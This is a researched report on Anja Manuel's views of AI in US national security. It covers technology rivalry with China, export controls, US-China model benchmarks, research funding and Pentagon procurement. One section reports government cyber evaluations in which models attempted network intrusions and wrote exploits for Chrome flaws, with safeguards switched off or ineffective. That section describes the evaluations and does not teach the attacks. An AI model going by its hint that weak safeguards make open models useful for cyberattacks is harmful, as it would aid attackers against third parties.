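# Anja Manuel's views on artificial intelligence in US national security and defense

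## Who Anja Manuel is and why she ties technology to national power

Anja Manuel is an American former diplomat, lawyer and consultant who writes and speaks on foreign policy and technology. She directs the Aspen Strategy Group, a bipartisan foreign-policy forum, and its companion public conference, the Aspen Security Forum. Her views on artificial intelligence (AI) rest on an older, broader claim that the country ahead in technology tends to lead the world. She concludes that the United States must stay ahead of China, mainly by funding its own science and attracting talent, and secondarily through restrictions on China.

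### Career and present posts

Manuel started out as an investment banker at Salomon Brothers in London and later practiced law at WilmerHale. From 2005 to 2007 she worked on Asia policy at the State Department as special assistant to Nicholas Burns, then under secretary for political affairs. She lectured at Stanford University from 2009 to 2019 and again since 2024, according to *Anja Manuel*, her biography at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), where she is an affiliate. She also sits on the corporate boards of Ripple Labs, a blockchain payments company, and Hims & Hers Health. She is a former member of the Defense Policy Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon. Aspen Security Forum's *Anja Manuel*, an older biography, lists her as a member under Secretary Lloyd Austin.

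Manuel cofounded the consulting firm Rice, Hadley, Gates & Manuel, which advises US companies on foreign markets. Her cofounders were Condoleezza Rice, secretary of state under George W. Bush; Stephen Hadley, Bush's national security adviser; and Robert Gates, defense secretary under Bush and Barack Obama. Rice also co-chairs the Aspen Strategy Group, according to the speaker list for Aspen Security Forum's *Fireside Chat with Condoleezza Rice and Robert M. Gates* (2024), so Manuel's commercial and public roles involve some of the same people.

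This matters because Manuel comments on rules that affect what American companies can sell, and to whom. For example, she sits on the Secure Innovation Advisory Board of Applied Materials, which says its products are used to make "virtually every new chip" (Talent4Boards, *Applied Materials appoints Rani Borkar to its Board of Directors*). Advanced chipmaking equipment falls under US export controls, which are legal limits on selling specified goods or technology abroad. None of this shows that clients shape her opinions. In December 2025 she called for denying China the most advanced chipmaking equipment, which an equipment maker with Chinese customers would be unlikely to ask for.

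### Roads, steamships and gunpowder

Manuel's premise is that the leading country in technology "tends to lead the world", as she told an Aspen audience in July 2024 on a panel transcribed in Aspen Security Forum's *The China Challenge* (2024). Her examples were Roman roads, Chinese gunpowder and British steamships. Six months later, in an interview with The Washington Times (2025), she used the same examples but dropped "tends to" and said this had "always been the case". The stronger version is much easier to refute because a single exception would disprove it.

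Manuel's three examples illustrate her claim but cannot test it, because she chose only powers that rose. A test would also need to include countries that led in technology and fell anyway, and countries that rose without a technological lead.

In the Roman case, cause and effect may also run the other way. Rome built many of its roads through land its armies had already taken, so its roads were at least as much a result of its power as a cause of it. The Persian Empire had a large road network before Rome did, and still fell to Alexander. *Collections* (2023), an essay on Roman roads from the history blog ACOUP, maps Persia's trunk roads, a system much larger than the single Royal Road that Herodotus described in the fifth century BC.

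Steamships fit her claim better. Steam let British gunboats fight their way up Chinese rivers in the Opium Wars, although Britain had already won command of the sea with sailing ships. Gunpowder fits it worst. The Chinese invented it, and the Song dynasty used it against the Mongols but still lost. Centuries later, European states used better guns against China.

So the gunpowder example supports a rather different thesis, that what counts is how well a state adopts a technology, regardless of who invented it. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, starts from a similar premise in *The Tech High Ground* (2026), writing that the countries that adapt are the ones that win great-power rivalries. Manuel has moved in the same direction. On a second panel in December 2025 (Aspen Security Forum, *The China Challenge*, 2025), she worried about how widely China was spreading its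 technology, even giving every schoolchild AI lessons.

Despite all this, a weaker form of her premise still holds. Technology is one of several sources of national power, and falling behind in it harms a country. This is especially true of dual-use technologies such as AI, advanced chips and biotechnology, which have both civilian and military applications, because a commercial lead in them can become a military one.

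### Why she thinks the leader also sets the values

Manuel has a second reason for wanting the United States to lead in technology, which she set out most fully with Thompson Paine and Pavneet Singh, a technology consultant who had worked on the National Security Council staff. In *Compete, Contest and Collaborate*, Manuel, Singh and Paine (2019) argue that the country that leads in a technology sets the norms and standards by which others develop and use it. They warn that if the United States gives up its lead, China's military could gain an edge in future conflicts, above all through AI and anti-satellite weapons. Chinese systems for watching and controlling citizens would also spread to other countries, and cyber war and autonomous weapons would develop without rules.

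The first of these is a worry about deterrence, which means keeping an adversary from acting by convincing it that the act would fail or do it more harm than good. *Compete, Contest, and Collaborate*, a chapter by Manuel, Singh and Paine in the Aspen volume *The Struggle for Power*, gives a shorter version of the proposal and lists four dangers. It puts lost economic growth first and adds the risk that a minor digital clash could grow into a shooting war.

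Most of the evidence for the argument about values concerns surveillance exports. Manuel returned to the argument in 2024, when she told the Aspen Security Forum that the part of China's Belt and Road program that scared her most was the "digital silk road", through which Beijing supplies surveillance technology to authoritarian friends. Such sales show that a supplier can equip a government that already wants to watch its people. They don't show that the technology leader's values then prevail elsewhere, and the 2019 proposal gives grounds for doubting that they do. Its third danger arises "because the United States has not led in setting the global norms", even though, according to the proposal, the country still led in technology at the time. A technological lead therefore gives a country the chance to write rules, but diplomacy is still needed. Manuel made roughly this point in a TEDx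 talk in Palo Alto in May 2019. According to the summary in FSI's *How to Win the Technology Race with China*, she wanted international norms for cyberwar and for robots in war "while we still have the edge".

### The 2019 proposal

The October 2019 proposal opens with how China obtains technology. Manuel and her colleagues list spying by some Chinese students and researchers at American universities, and the theft of trade secrets, as illicit methods. They repeat a private commission's estimate that intellectual property theft costs $180 billion to $540 billion a year, and in an endnote they cite a critic who doubts that anyone can measure the cost. They also list as illicit the protectionism that keeps American internet firms out of China, although it shelters companies such as Tencent and Baidu from competition and doesn't take technology from anyone.

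The authors list more legal routes than illegal ones. China subsidizes competitors in strategic sectors, buys into American companies, mines open-source databases, enters research partnerships and recruits scientists back from the United States. It also requires foreign companies to hand over technology as a condition of doing business there. The authors count this requirement as legal, but their conclusion lists it with espionage as something China must not do. They also include "real innovation" by companies such as Huawei and the drone maker DJI, a route that no law could close.

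The authors write in their list that Chinese venture investment in the United States reached $72 billion in 2015, or 16% of all US venture investment. This is wrong as stated, because it would make the whole US venture market $450 billion, several times its actual size that year. FSI's summary of the TEDx talk gives a more believable figure, that Chinese investors took part in 10 to 16% of US venture deals.

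The authors use "contest" to mean defense. They support the 2018 law that tightened the screening of foreign investment, but find it too broad because it also covers investors from NATO allies. They want a panel of scientists and business people to keep redefining which technologies are critical. They also want companies that steal or coerce to face sanctions, trade cases and the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts sales to the firms on it, but they want these penalties to be narrow too. They accept shutting Huawei out of the American 5G market but object that the 2019 listing also cut it off from Google's Android system, which hurt American companies without improving security. They would also sanction Chinese officials who carry out abuses against the Uyghurs.

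Under "compete" the measures are larger and cost far more:

- A "Tech 10" would coordinate export controls, investment rules, research and norms for safe AI. Its founding members would be the United States and Canada, three European powers (Britain, France and Germany), Israel, and four countries of the Indo-Pacific: Australia, India, Japan and South Korea.
- Federal research spending would rise to at least 1% of GDP, with a government fund to match private money in neglected sectors and a few "moonshots", for which the authors suggest artificial general intelligence or a quantum supercomputer.
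- Schools would teach computer science as a core subject, and Congress would revive its Office of Technology Assessment, which it had defunded in the 1990s.
- More foreign graduates would get visas. Chinese students could still come, with limits on a few sensitive research topics and strict punishment for anyone caught spying.

"Collaborate" is the shortest part. The authors would accept Chinese private capital that passes security screening, work with Beijing on climate change and nuclear non-proliferation, and use Chinese success in fields without military importance. Their example is solar panels, where Chinese investment had cut the cost of American installations.

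The proposal treats China mainly as a taker of Western technology, though it acknowledges that China was years ahead in deploying 5G. Manuel has since shifted her emphasis. In *China's New Technology Trap*, a July 2026 article in The Wire China, she writes that the story that "we invent, they copy us" is badly out of date, and that American companies may now need Chinese technology just as Beijing tightens its own legal control over it. Her case for investing at home still holds, but several of the proposal's defensive measures assume that America has the secrets worth guarding.

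### Hobbling the opponent or running faster

By 2024 Manuel was comparing defense and offense to two ways of winning a race. She told the Aspen Security Forum that you can hobble the other runner or run faster yourself, and said the hobbling was the job of Alan Estevez, who was sitting beside her and ran export controls at the Commerce Department. In *The failure of US industrial policy and ‘China containment’ looms*, the *South China Morning Post* columnist Lo wrote that she had confirmed what many Chinese already suspected, that Washington was out to injure a competitor. Lo also quoted her call to run faster, which he equated with industrial policy, and his headline forecast that both approaches would fail.

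The Biden administration imposed these controls on October 7, 2022, restricting sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them, and Japan and the Netherlands followed, according to Bloomberg's *The ‘Tech War’ With China Is More of a Great Race*. The chips matter because companies use them to train foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks.

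Manuel's doubts go back to 2019, when she warned that "walls won't work" because design, manufacture and assembly were already spread across many countries, and breaking up those supply chains would hurt Americans as much as the Chinese. At the Aspen Security Forum in December 2025, she said that a country can do only so much to hobble an opponent, and "in the end, it's not very much". She argued that China does not intend to stay dependent on American technology and is racing to replace it. She also thought the Biden administration had gone "a little far" in what it controlled.

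She still supports controls where the United States and its allies hold a choke point, and would deny China the most advanced chips and the equipment that makes them. She called it a mistake to let Nvidia sell China its H200 chip, even though better ones existed. She also complained of "back and forth" in policy. According to the venture capital firm a16z, Washington banned sales of a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, in April 2025 and within months allowed them for a 15% fee.

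Defenders of controls answer that they are meant to keep China behind, and that nobody expected them to stop its progress. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made this case on the same stage in 2024. He said chips available to Americans were already two to three times as powerful as China's, and he expected the factor to reach five and then ten. Since AI models improve with scale, a country with weaker chips must spend far more to keep up. He credited the choice of target, above all the Dutch company ASML, whose chipmaking machines have no substitute. Estevez was more modest. He said China would keep advancing despite the controls, but the chip in Huawei's celebrated 2023 phone was worse than the one in its 2019 phone. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, goes further and expects computing power to be the decisive factor in the AI competition. He argues that China's best AI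 chips are falling further behind, in significant part because of the controls.

This is a good reply, and Manuel's own position concedes much of it, because selling H200s would matter little if hobbling achieved as little as she says. The real disagreement is about how many things to control and for how long, and history supports her on that. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) examines CoCom, the Western system that restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc. It finds that the list of controlled goods grew over time, which weakened enforcement and tempted members to defect. The Soviet Union obtained key technologies anyway.

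CoCom hardly faced the problem that open-weight AI models pose, since anyone can download and run their trained parameters. Limits on chips can slow the training of such models but cannot recall them once they are released. Manuel, who like many others calls these models "open source", now includes Chinese ones alongside chips when she describes the race, according to CISAC's *Entering Era with 'Extreme Cyberwarfare Enabled by AI'*. Washington has also tried to control models directly, which works only if the owner has not released the parameters. In 2026 the Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic a private letter restricting foreign access to one of its models, as the analyst Chris McGuire described on ChinaTalk.

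Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that the United States and China are not on the same path to AI leadership, so it is misleading to describe a race with one finish line and one winner. His objection applies more to Manuel's language than to her program, since better schools and laboratories would be worth having even without a race.

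### The case for research money

For Manuel, running faster starts with public funding for basic science. In January 2025 she told The Washington Times that the neglected part of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 was the $173 billion meant for government research, and she urged the new Trump administration to restore it. She had put the figure at $175 billion at Aspen the previous summer. Both figures are close to the usual total for the Act's science provisions, about $174 billion over several years.

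The Act authorized most of that money without providing it. An authorization act permits a program and names a sum for it, and a separate appropriations act provides the money. The Act paid for its semiconductor subsidies directly but only authorized the science funding. For the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine, the Act authorized about $15.6 billion for fiscal 2024, and Congress appropriated about $9 billion. So Manuel is right about the shortfall. But the $173 billion also includes what the agencies would have received anyway, so the new money at stake was a good deal less.

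Some of her other figures need care. In 2024 she compared about $19 billion for the foundation "and their partners" with $50 billion of Chinese research spending, but the American figure leaves out medical and military research. According to the 2019 paper she wrote with colleagues, all federal research came to 0.7% of GDP, or roughly $150 billion. That paper also describes a rise to 1% of GDP as an increase "of" about $200 billion. With GDP near $21 trillion, the increase would have been about $60 billion. The book chapter by Manuel and colleagues has the correct wording, an increase "to" $200 billion. In December 2025 she said the foundation's budget had been cut by another 56%, but that is about the cut the White House had proposed for fiscal 2026, and Congress had not enacted it.

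She also told the newspaper, in the reporter's paraphrase, that each dollar of basic research returns $5 of value to society. The article gives no source. The ratio looks like the cautious end of an estimate that the economists Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers published in 2020, though that link is an inference. They imagine a country that stops all research for one year. It saves what it would have spent, a share *s* of GDP, and loses one year's growth *g* for good. At a discount rate *r*, a permanent loss of *g* is worth *g*/*r* today, so the return per dollar is:

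return = *g* / (*r* × *s*)

With growth of 1.8%, a discount rate of 5% and research at 2.7% of GDP, that gives 0.018 / (0.05 × 0.027), or about $13. Jones and Summers then allow for the years before research produces returns and for the investment needed to put it to use, and find it hard to get the figure below about $4.

The five-dollar figure is therefore defensible, but it is an average over all research, including private product development. Manuel applies it to additional federal spending on basic science, where the return could be higher or lower. The return also goes to society at large, which does not necessarily give the US a lead over China. Most basic research is published openly, and her 2019 paper lists mining open Western research among China's legal routes to technology. The spending would widen an American lead only if American companies and agencies used the results sooner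 than Chinese ones.

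## Whether the United States or China leads in AI

Manuel wants the United States to stay ahead of China in AI. Her public remarks since January 2025 suggest that she thinks the United States is narrowly ahead in AI but behind China in several related technologies. Tests from 2026 show a wider American lead in the most capable models than her remarks suggest, especially in hacking. Her remarks about open-weight models, where Chinese companies lead, are better supported.

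### Her statements since DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its model R1 on January 20, 2025, and American technology shares fell sharply a week later. Manuel told The Washington Times that week that the Chinese were "really world-class at AI" and that DeepSeek's model was "virtually as good as our foundation models", or in some areas better. She also said China was catching up rapidly, so she presumably thought the United States was still ahead overall. The reporter paraphrased her as wanting the country to keep its lead in AI, semiconductor production and 5G. The last two were odd to list as American leads, since Taiwan made most of the world's advanced chips and her own 2019 paper had put China years ahead in deploying 5G.

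Two weeks later she was a guest on Possible, a podcast that the investor Reid Hoffman hosts with Aria Finger. The show notes for the episode, *Anja Manuel on AI, China, and national security* (2025), list a segment on where the two countries rank but don't give her answer. According to an automated digest of the episode, she called for American leadership across dual-use technologies, including biotechnology and financial technology, not just in foundation models.

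In May 2025 she discussed data centers on The Circuit, Emily Chang's interview program. The Hoover Institution's (2025) one-sentence summary of her part covers the global race to build AI infrastructure and why democracies must lead it. The notice for CISAC's *Inside OpenAI's Stargate Megafactory with Sam Altman* (2025) mentions only how tariffs could affect Stargate, OpenAI's data center project. Neither summary gives her view on which country was ahead.

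By July 2026 her tone had changed. In "China's New Technology Trap", an article for The Wire China, she wrote that China is "rapidly becoming the world's laboratory" and a real leader in open-source AI models, drones, robotics, electric vehicles and batteries. She also spoke to the journalist David Gura at that year's Aspen Security Forum, probably in mid-July, based on the date of one of the forum's panels, *What's Next* (2026). According to CISAC's one-sentence summary of the interview, she said open models like DeepSeek are "nearly as good" as Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. The summary quotes only those three words, so she may have attached conditions that it leaves out.

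The Trump administration describes the gap very differently. In a clip that opens a 2026 episode of Brookings' *The Beijing Brief*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China is second and "trailing substantially".

### DeepSeek and its rivals in January 2025

Manuel's description of DeepSeek as "virtually as good" and "in some areas even better" was accurate for the models then on sale, judging by DeepSeek's own figures. DeepSeek's paper on R1 compared the model with OpenAI's o1, the best-known of the "reasoning" models, which write out their working before they answer. R1 scored 79.8% on a competition mathematics exam, compared with 79.2% for o1, and 49.2% on a test of fixing bugs in real software, compared with 48.9%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, o1 led by 75.7% to 71.5%.

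The comparison left out o3, a model OpenAI had announced but not yet released. In December 2024 OpenAI had reported that o3 scored 87.7% on the same science questions and 71.7% on the software task. DeepSeek had therefore matched what Americans could buy, but the best American laboratory was already well ahead. The result was still a shock. Adam Segal explained on a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) podcast that people had assumed America was far ahead because it had better chips and models cost huge sums to develop.

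Later in 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in tests that the best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark. In software engineering and hacking, the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

### How near "nearly as good" is

The Mythos remark is harder to defend. DeepSeek's strongest model at the time was V4 Pro, which CAISI (2026) had tested in April 2026 and placed about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI compared V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which is a reasonable stand-in for Mythos because the British government's testers saw some of their largest jumps in hacking ability from those two models.

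| Benchmark | What it tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 74% | 81% |
| PortBench | Rewriting software tools in another programming language | 44% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difficult hacking puzzles | 32% | 71% |

Anyone who looked only at the first row could honestly say "nearly as good". But DeepSeek had already answered 90% of those questions, so no rival could have beaten it by more than 10 points, however capable it was. The hacking puzzles leave more room, and there GPT-5.5 solved more than twice as many. (CAISI estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from a sample of the puzzles.)

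CAISI's method makes it possible to work out how one difference in ability can look small on easy tasks and large on hard ones. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and takes the chance of success to be:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The odds of success, p / (1 − p), therefore differ between two models by the same factor on every task. CAISI reports ability on a scale where each 200 points triple the odds. GPT-5.5 scores 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800, a difference of 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds of success are 3^(460/200), or about 12.5, times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

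On an easy task that DeepSeek solves 90% of the time, its odds are 9 to 1, so GPT-5.5's are about 112 to 1, or a 99% chance. The gap is 9 points. On a hard task that DeepSeek solves 10% of the time, its odds are 1 to 9 and GPT-5.5's are about 1.4 to 1, or a 58% chance. The gap is 48 points, although neither model has changed. Actual scores stray from this pattern because real models are stronger in some subjects than in others, but it explains why a nearly saturated benchmark is a poor guide to who leads.

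The lag in months also depends on which tests are used. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI, which chose its tests in advance and included some that outsiders could not have trained on, found V4 Pro about equal to GPT-5, which was eight months old. Even when the tests are the same, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the analyst scaling01, describes three ways to date the gap: by the next American model above the Chinese one, by the next one below it, or by trend lines through both countries' results. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a Mozilla report that puts Chinese open-weight models only four months behind.

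Manuel was speaking about AI-enabled cyberwarfare, so hacking tests are the fairest check on her remark. Britain's AI Security Institute measured the gap in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On short tasks, it found DeepSeek V4 Pro five months behind the best closed models, whose owners keep the parameters private, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, four months behind. On a simulated attack against a whole corporate network, GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind, and DeepSeek did worse than a seven-month-old Anthropic model that was not at the frontier when it was new.

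Moonshot AI released a stronger Chinese model, Kimi K3, on July 16, during the forum. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes joint tests by the British and American institutes. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps on the simulated network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The institutes also asked it to write working attacks for 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The American models achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker chooses on the victim's machine, for an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

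Two details of the same tests support Manuel's view. Kimi K3 completed the entire network attack once in ten tries. Only four publicly released models had done so before, all of them closed. The testers had also switched off the American models' safeguards, which stay on in the public versions, while Kimi K3's safeguards did nothing to stop it from attacking. The practical gap for a criminal choosing a tool is therefore smaller than the gap in scores. Lawfare comes close to her view, judging open-weight models already "extremely useful" for organizing various kinds of cyberattack.

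Her remark may have been more premature than baseless. Anthropic's Mythos Preview dates from April 2026, so an open-weight model four to eight months behind would match it between August and December. However, AISI warns that past gaps don't predict whether open models will repeat Mythos's jump. A later estimate gives no sign that the gap is closing. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

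### Four kinds of lead

Much of the disagreement between Manuel and Bessent comes from treating "AI" as one contest. A country can lead in model quality, computing power, adoption of its open-weight models, or use of AI in its factories and armed forces without leading in the others.

The United States has the best models. Besides the government tests, evidence for this comes from LMArena, a website where users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Chinese models have reached LMArena's top five, but none has taken and held first place, according to the State of AI Report.

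America's lead is larger in computing power than in models, and Manuel's comparisons of models miss it. Jordan Schneider, who founded ChinaTalk, puts the West's advantage in advanced chips at 10 to 15 times, according to the episode notes for Unsupervised Learning's *Jordan Schneider, Host of China Talk, on AI Race* (2025). The figure is rough, and the notes don't give its basis. Companies need chips to train a model, run it for customers, and try out ideas for the next one. A Chinese company could therefore match an American model and still be unable to run nearly as many copies of it. Schneider made the broader case for the importance of computing power in July 2026, on CFR's *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute*.

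China leads in open-weight models, as Manuel wrote. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and that no American one matches them on price and performance. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the frontier models the United States has bet on could be losing ground to these cheaper ones.

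How much cheaper Chinese models are depends on the comparison. AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 for each hacking task it could reliably solve, while Anthropic's Opus 4.5, a former frontier model of similar skill, cost $12.50. CAISI compared DeepSeek with GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model of about the same general ability, and found that DeepSeek ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Chinese models are therefore much cheaper than the large American models they catch up with, but American companies also sell small models at similar prices.

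Evidence is scarcest on practical use. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security that Huxiu carried in Chinese translation, finds that Chinese models are entering manufacturing, energy and the car industry. It considers them good enough to support intelligence analysis and military planning, but their power needs and slow responses have so far prevented wide deployment. Most of the Chinese strengths Manuel lists, including drones, robots and electric cars, concern practical use, and a country could lead in all three without having the best language model.

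### Whether Beijing is closing access

The "trap" in Manuel's title is Beijing's tighter legal control over its technology, which already applies to batteries. In July 2025 China added techniques for making battery cathodes to its list of controlled exports, so companies need a license to take them abroad.

The opposite was true of AI models when she wrote. Moonshot planned to let anyone download Kimi K3 within eleven days of its launch, so her warning applies to the models that come next. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) thinks that China's most powerful models are unlikely to stay free to download. The House committee reports that Chinese developers have begun trying to make money from the users they have gained. According to CAISI (2026), Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and a market value of $65 billion by July 2026. Investors who pay that much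 will want more revenue. If Chinese developers do stop releasing their best models for download, their reasons may be as much commercial as legal.

### Whether China now invents

Manuel supports her claim that China no longer merely copies by citing the Critical Technology Tracker of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra. The tracker measures research by taking the most-cited tenth of scientific papers on each technology from a five-year period and crediting them to the countries where their authors work. China came first in 57 of 64 technologies in the August 2024 update.

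That is good evidence for calling China a laboratory, but it doesn't show what a country can build or put into service. The difference is clearest in chips, where the 2024 update ranked China first in research on advanced design and manufacturing when no Chinese company could make a chip to match Nvidia's best. The tracker probably also overstates China's position in AI, because the American companies with the strongest models publish little about how they make them.

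In a more direct objection, the House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and added that American firms were helping to supply the training data. The usual method is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The think tank SCSP, which Eric Schmidt founded, makes the same charge in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*.

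Distillation is a common technique and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

The test results partly fit the committee's account. A company that learns from another's model should stay a few months behind it and do worst on tasks where that model provides the least to learn from. American companies block many requests for help with cyberattacks, which leaves less to learn from in that area. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness at such tasks. But a shortage of chips could produce the same pattern.

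Distillation doesn't explain everything DeepSeek did, either. Its R1 paper explained how to train a model to reason by rewarding correct answers, while OpenAI was keeping its own method secret, and researchers elsewhere adopted DeepSeek's approach. Outside AI, copying explains even less. *Juggernaut or Embers of a Dying Fire* (2025), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, rejects intellectual property theft and state capitalism as sufficient explanations for China's rise, and gives weight to its international links and to specific government policies. Manuel's correction of the old story is therefore soundest for batteries and electric cars. Chinese companies do invent in language models, but their best models still follow American ones, and nobody outside those companies knows how much their models owe to the American ones.

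## How the Pentagon and intelligence agencies should take up commercial AI

Manuel expects AI to strengthen American cyber defense, intelligence and military operations, and she wants the government to set limits on it. Most of the detailed proposals for doing this come from colleagues whose essays she collected in 2024, who commonly complain that the Pentagon is too slow. It is still slow with small companies and hardware. But by 2026 commercial models were reaching American forces quickly, and the harder problems were testing them, training people to use them and maintaining good relations with the companies that make them.

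### Manuel's own remarks

In October 2024 Manuel said in an Aspen Strategy Group press release, *The New Battlefield; AI and the Future of Global Warfare*, that the United States would "undoubtedly make great strides" in those three fields by using AI. She added that the government must also set guardrails against the new security threats AI creates.

Manuel discussed the practical side of adoption for about eight minutes of her February 2025 interview on the podcast *Possible*. The show notes list examples of AI in national security work, obstacles to using more of it, and ways to connect agencies with the newest technology as topics, but don't give her answers. An automated digest of the episode mentions procurement problems at the Defense Department and lists "streamlined government processes" among the ways to keep the American lead. She also appeared on *Navigating National Security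 in the age of AI*, a podcast from the Washington think tank CSIS. Its description introduces the essays she had collected but doesn't give her own views on procurement.

It is a reasonable inference that she thinks the Pentagon buys too slowly. The remedies discussed below belong to the people who proposed them.

### From a requirement to a contract

Procurement is how the government specifies, buys and pays for equipment and software. At the Pentagon it normally starts with a requirement, a formal description of something the forces need and don't have. Officials then find money for it in the budget before asking companies for proposals, choosing one or more, and supervising the work against the requirement. *Pentagon: Buy Commercial Already* (2022), from MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, finds that a major system traditionally enters service more than a decade after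 the Pentagon recognizes the need.

The budget process causes much of the delay. As a16z explains to startups, the Pentagon plans its spending in a rolling five-year program that it updates once a year. Each service usually settles its part in the summer, the president sends a budget to Congress the following winter, and the fiscal year begins in October. If a unit discovers a useful product in September 2026, its service has already submitted its plan for fiscal 2028. The product must wait for the fiscal 2029 plan, whose money arrives in October 2028 at the earliest. That is a 25-month wait even if everyone agrees and Congress passes the budget on time. When Congress is late, it keeps agencies running on temporary funding bills that generally bar new programs.

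This is tolerable for a warship, which will look much the same in 25 months. An AI developer may replace its model several times in that period, and War on the Rocks describes the best models as improving monthly. A precise requirement would therefore commit the Pentagon to an obsolete product, while a vague one would give officials little basis for comparing bids. Congress also funds research, purchases and upkeep separately, although a single software update can be all three.

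### One tool, from trial to wide use

Suppose a small company's AI program reads aircraft maintenance records and predicts which parts will fail. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, runs a quick competition and pays for a prototype. One squadron tries it for six months, and fewer of its aircraft are grounded for lack of parts.

In *Valley of Death*, Magnuson describes startups that deliver a prototype as promised, then find when the trial money runs out that the Pentagon has no funds to adopt it. The "death" is usually the company's, because it can't pay its bills while an agency works through the budget process.

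Suppose this company survives because other squadrons like the program and find some spare money, but each negotiates its own contract, often at the last minute. Radha Plumb, who led the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) under Biden, met the head of a real company in this position. Plumb (2025) writes in *A Blueprint for Digital Transformation at the Department of Defense* that many parts of the department relied on his translation app, but they bought it separately and paid high prices. He couldn't plan ahead, and the department got no bulk discount.

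To reach every squadron, the maintenance program needs its own place in the five-year plan, with money for updates and support. CNAS (2026), a defense think tank, calls this step the "second valley of death" and finds that far fewer companies cross it than reach production. The imagined program is most likely to stall here because, despite its revenue, satisfied users and evidence that it works, a service would have to take money from something else every year to pay for it.

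### The 2024 Aspen collection

Manuel introduced the Aspen Strategy Group's *Intelligent Defense* (2024), a collection of 15 essays and op-eds that grew out of the group's summer workshop that year. Their topics range from deepfakes to energy supply, and in one she argues for limited mandatory testing of AI. The group states that the opinions in each piece are the writer's own. Several pieces address adoption, and they differ over what has to change.

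Mark Esper, defense secretary in Trump's first term, wants the Pentagon to take more risk. In Military Times' *America’s Future Advantage Depends on Quick Adoption of Advanced Tech* (2024), he argues that cheap drones with easily changed software have given Ukraine an advantage over a larger army. He wants far more spending on AI and robotics, commercial standards wherever possible, a central store for the department's data, and much more testing of prototypes. He would also deploy systems the forces need without waiting for 100% confidence in them, as long as they follow the ethical principles he issued in 2020. Esper is a partner at Red Cell, a venture capital firm that builds defense companies, so he has a financial interest in the Pentagon buying faster.

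In *DIU and CDAO*, Beck and Plumb (2025) concentrate on data and computing. Doug Beck ran DIU at the time. The paper's best example is a fleet of underwater drones that hunt for mines. When the Navy moved the drones to new waters, their software began to report mines that weren't there. A commercial developer would have retrained the model and sent out an update. The Navy's networks were separate, so it had to fly hard drives from place to place, and each update took six months. DIU held a competition for commercial tools that manage this work and, with the Navy, cut the update time to a few days during an exercise.

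Beck and Plumb also want contracts to require suppliers to provide open interfaces, so that other companies' software can connect to theirs, and to deliver test data with each model, so that the Pentagon can check whether an update has made the model worse. The contracts should also keep the government in control of its own data. These conditions would let the government change suppliers without starting again.

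David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, contributed "Ukraine's Lessons for the Pentagon" with Andy Yakulis. He has more recently emphasized how armies fight. In CBS News' *Ex-CIA director David Petraeus says U.S. needs to learn "whole new concept of warfare" from Ukraine*, he says that giving an armored battalion 50 drones is not innovation, and that armies should replace such battalions with drone battalions. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarizes an op-ed in which he and a coauthor, Flanagan, warn that the Pentagon could waste the $54.6 billion it has requested for autonomous warfare. They write that a drone is merely "an asset on a spreadsheet" without trained operators, maintenance and a doctrine for its use.

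AI appeals to intelligence agencies mainly because it can sort more material than people can read. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Ewbank, 2024) describes OSIRIS, a CIA platform that summarizes publicly available information and answers questions through a chatbot. Specialists use it to find material, question their assumptions and explore alternatives, but it doesn't write finished intelligence reports. Jennifer Ewbank, who ran the CIA's digital innovation until early 2024, adds that AI can help officers identify people worth recruiting as sources. She still expects to need spies, because some secrets exist only in the minds of dictators and terrorists.

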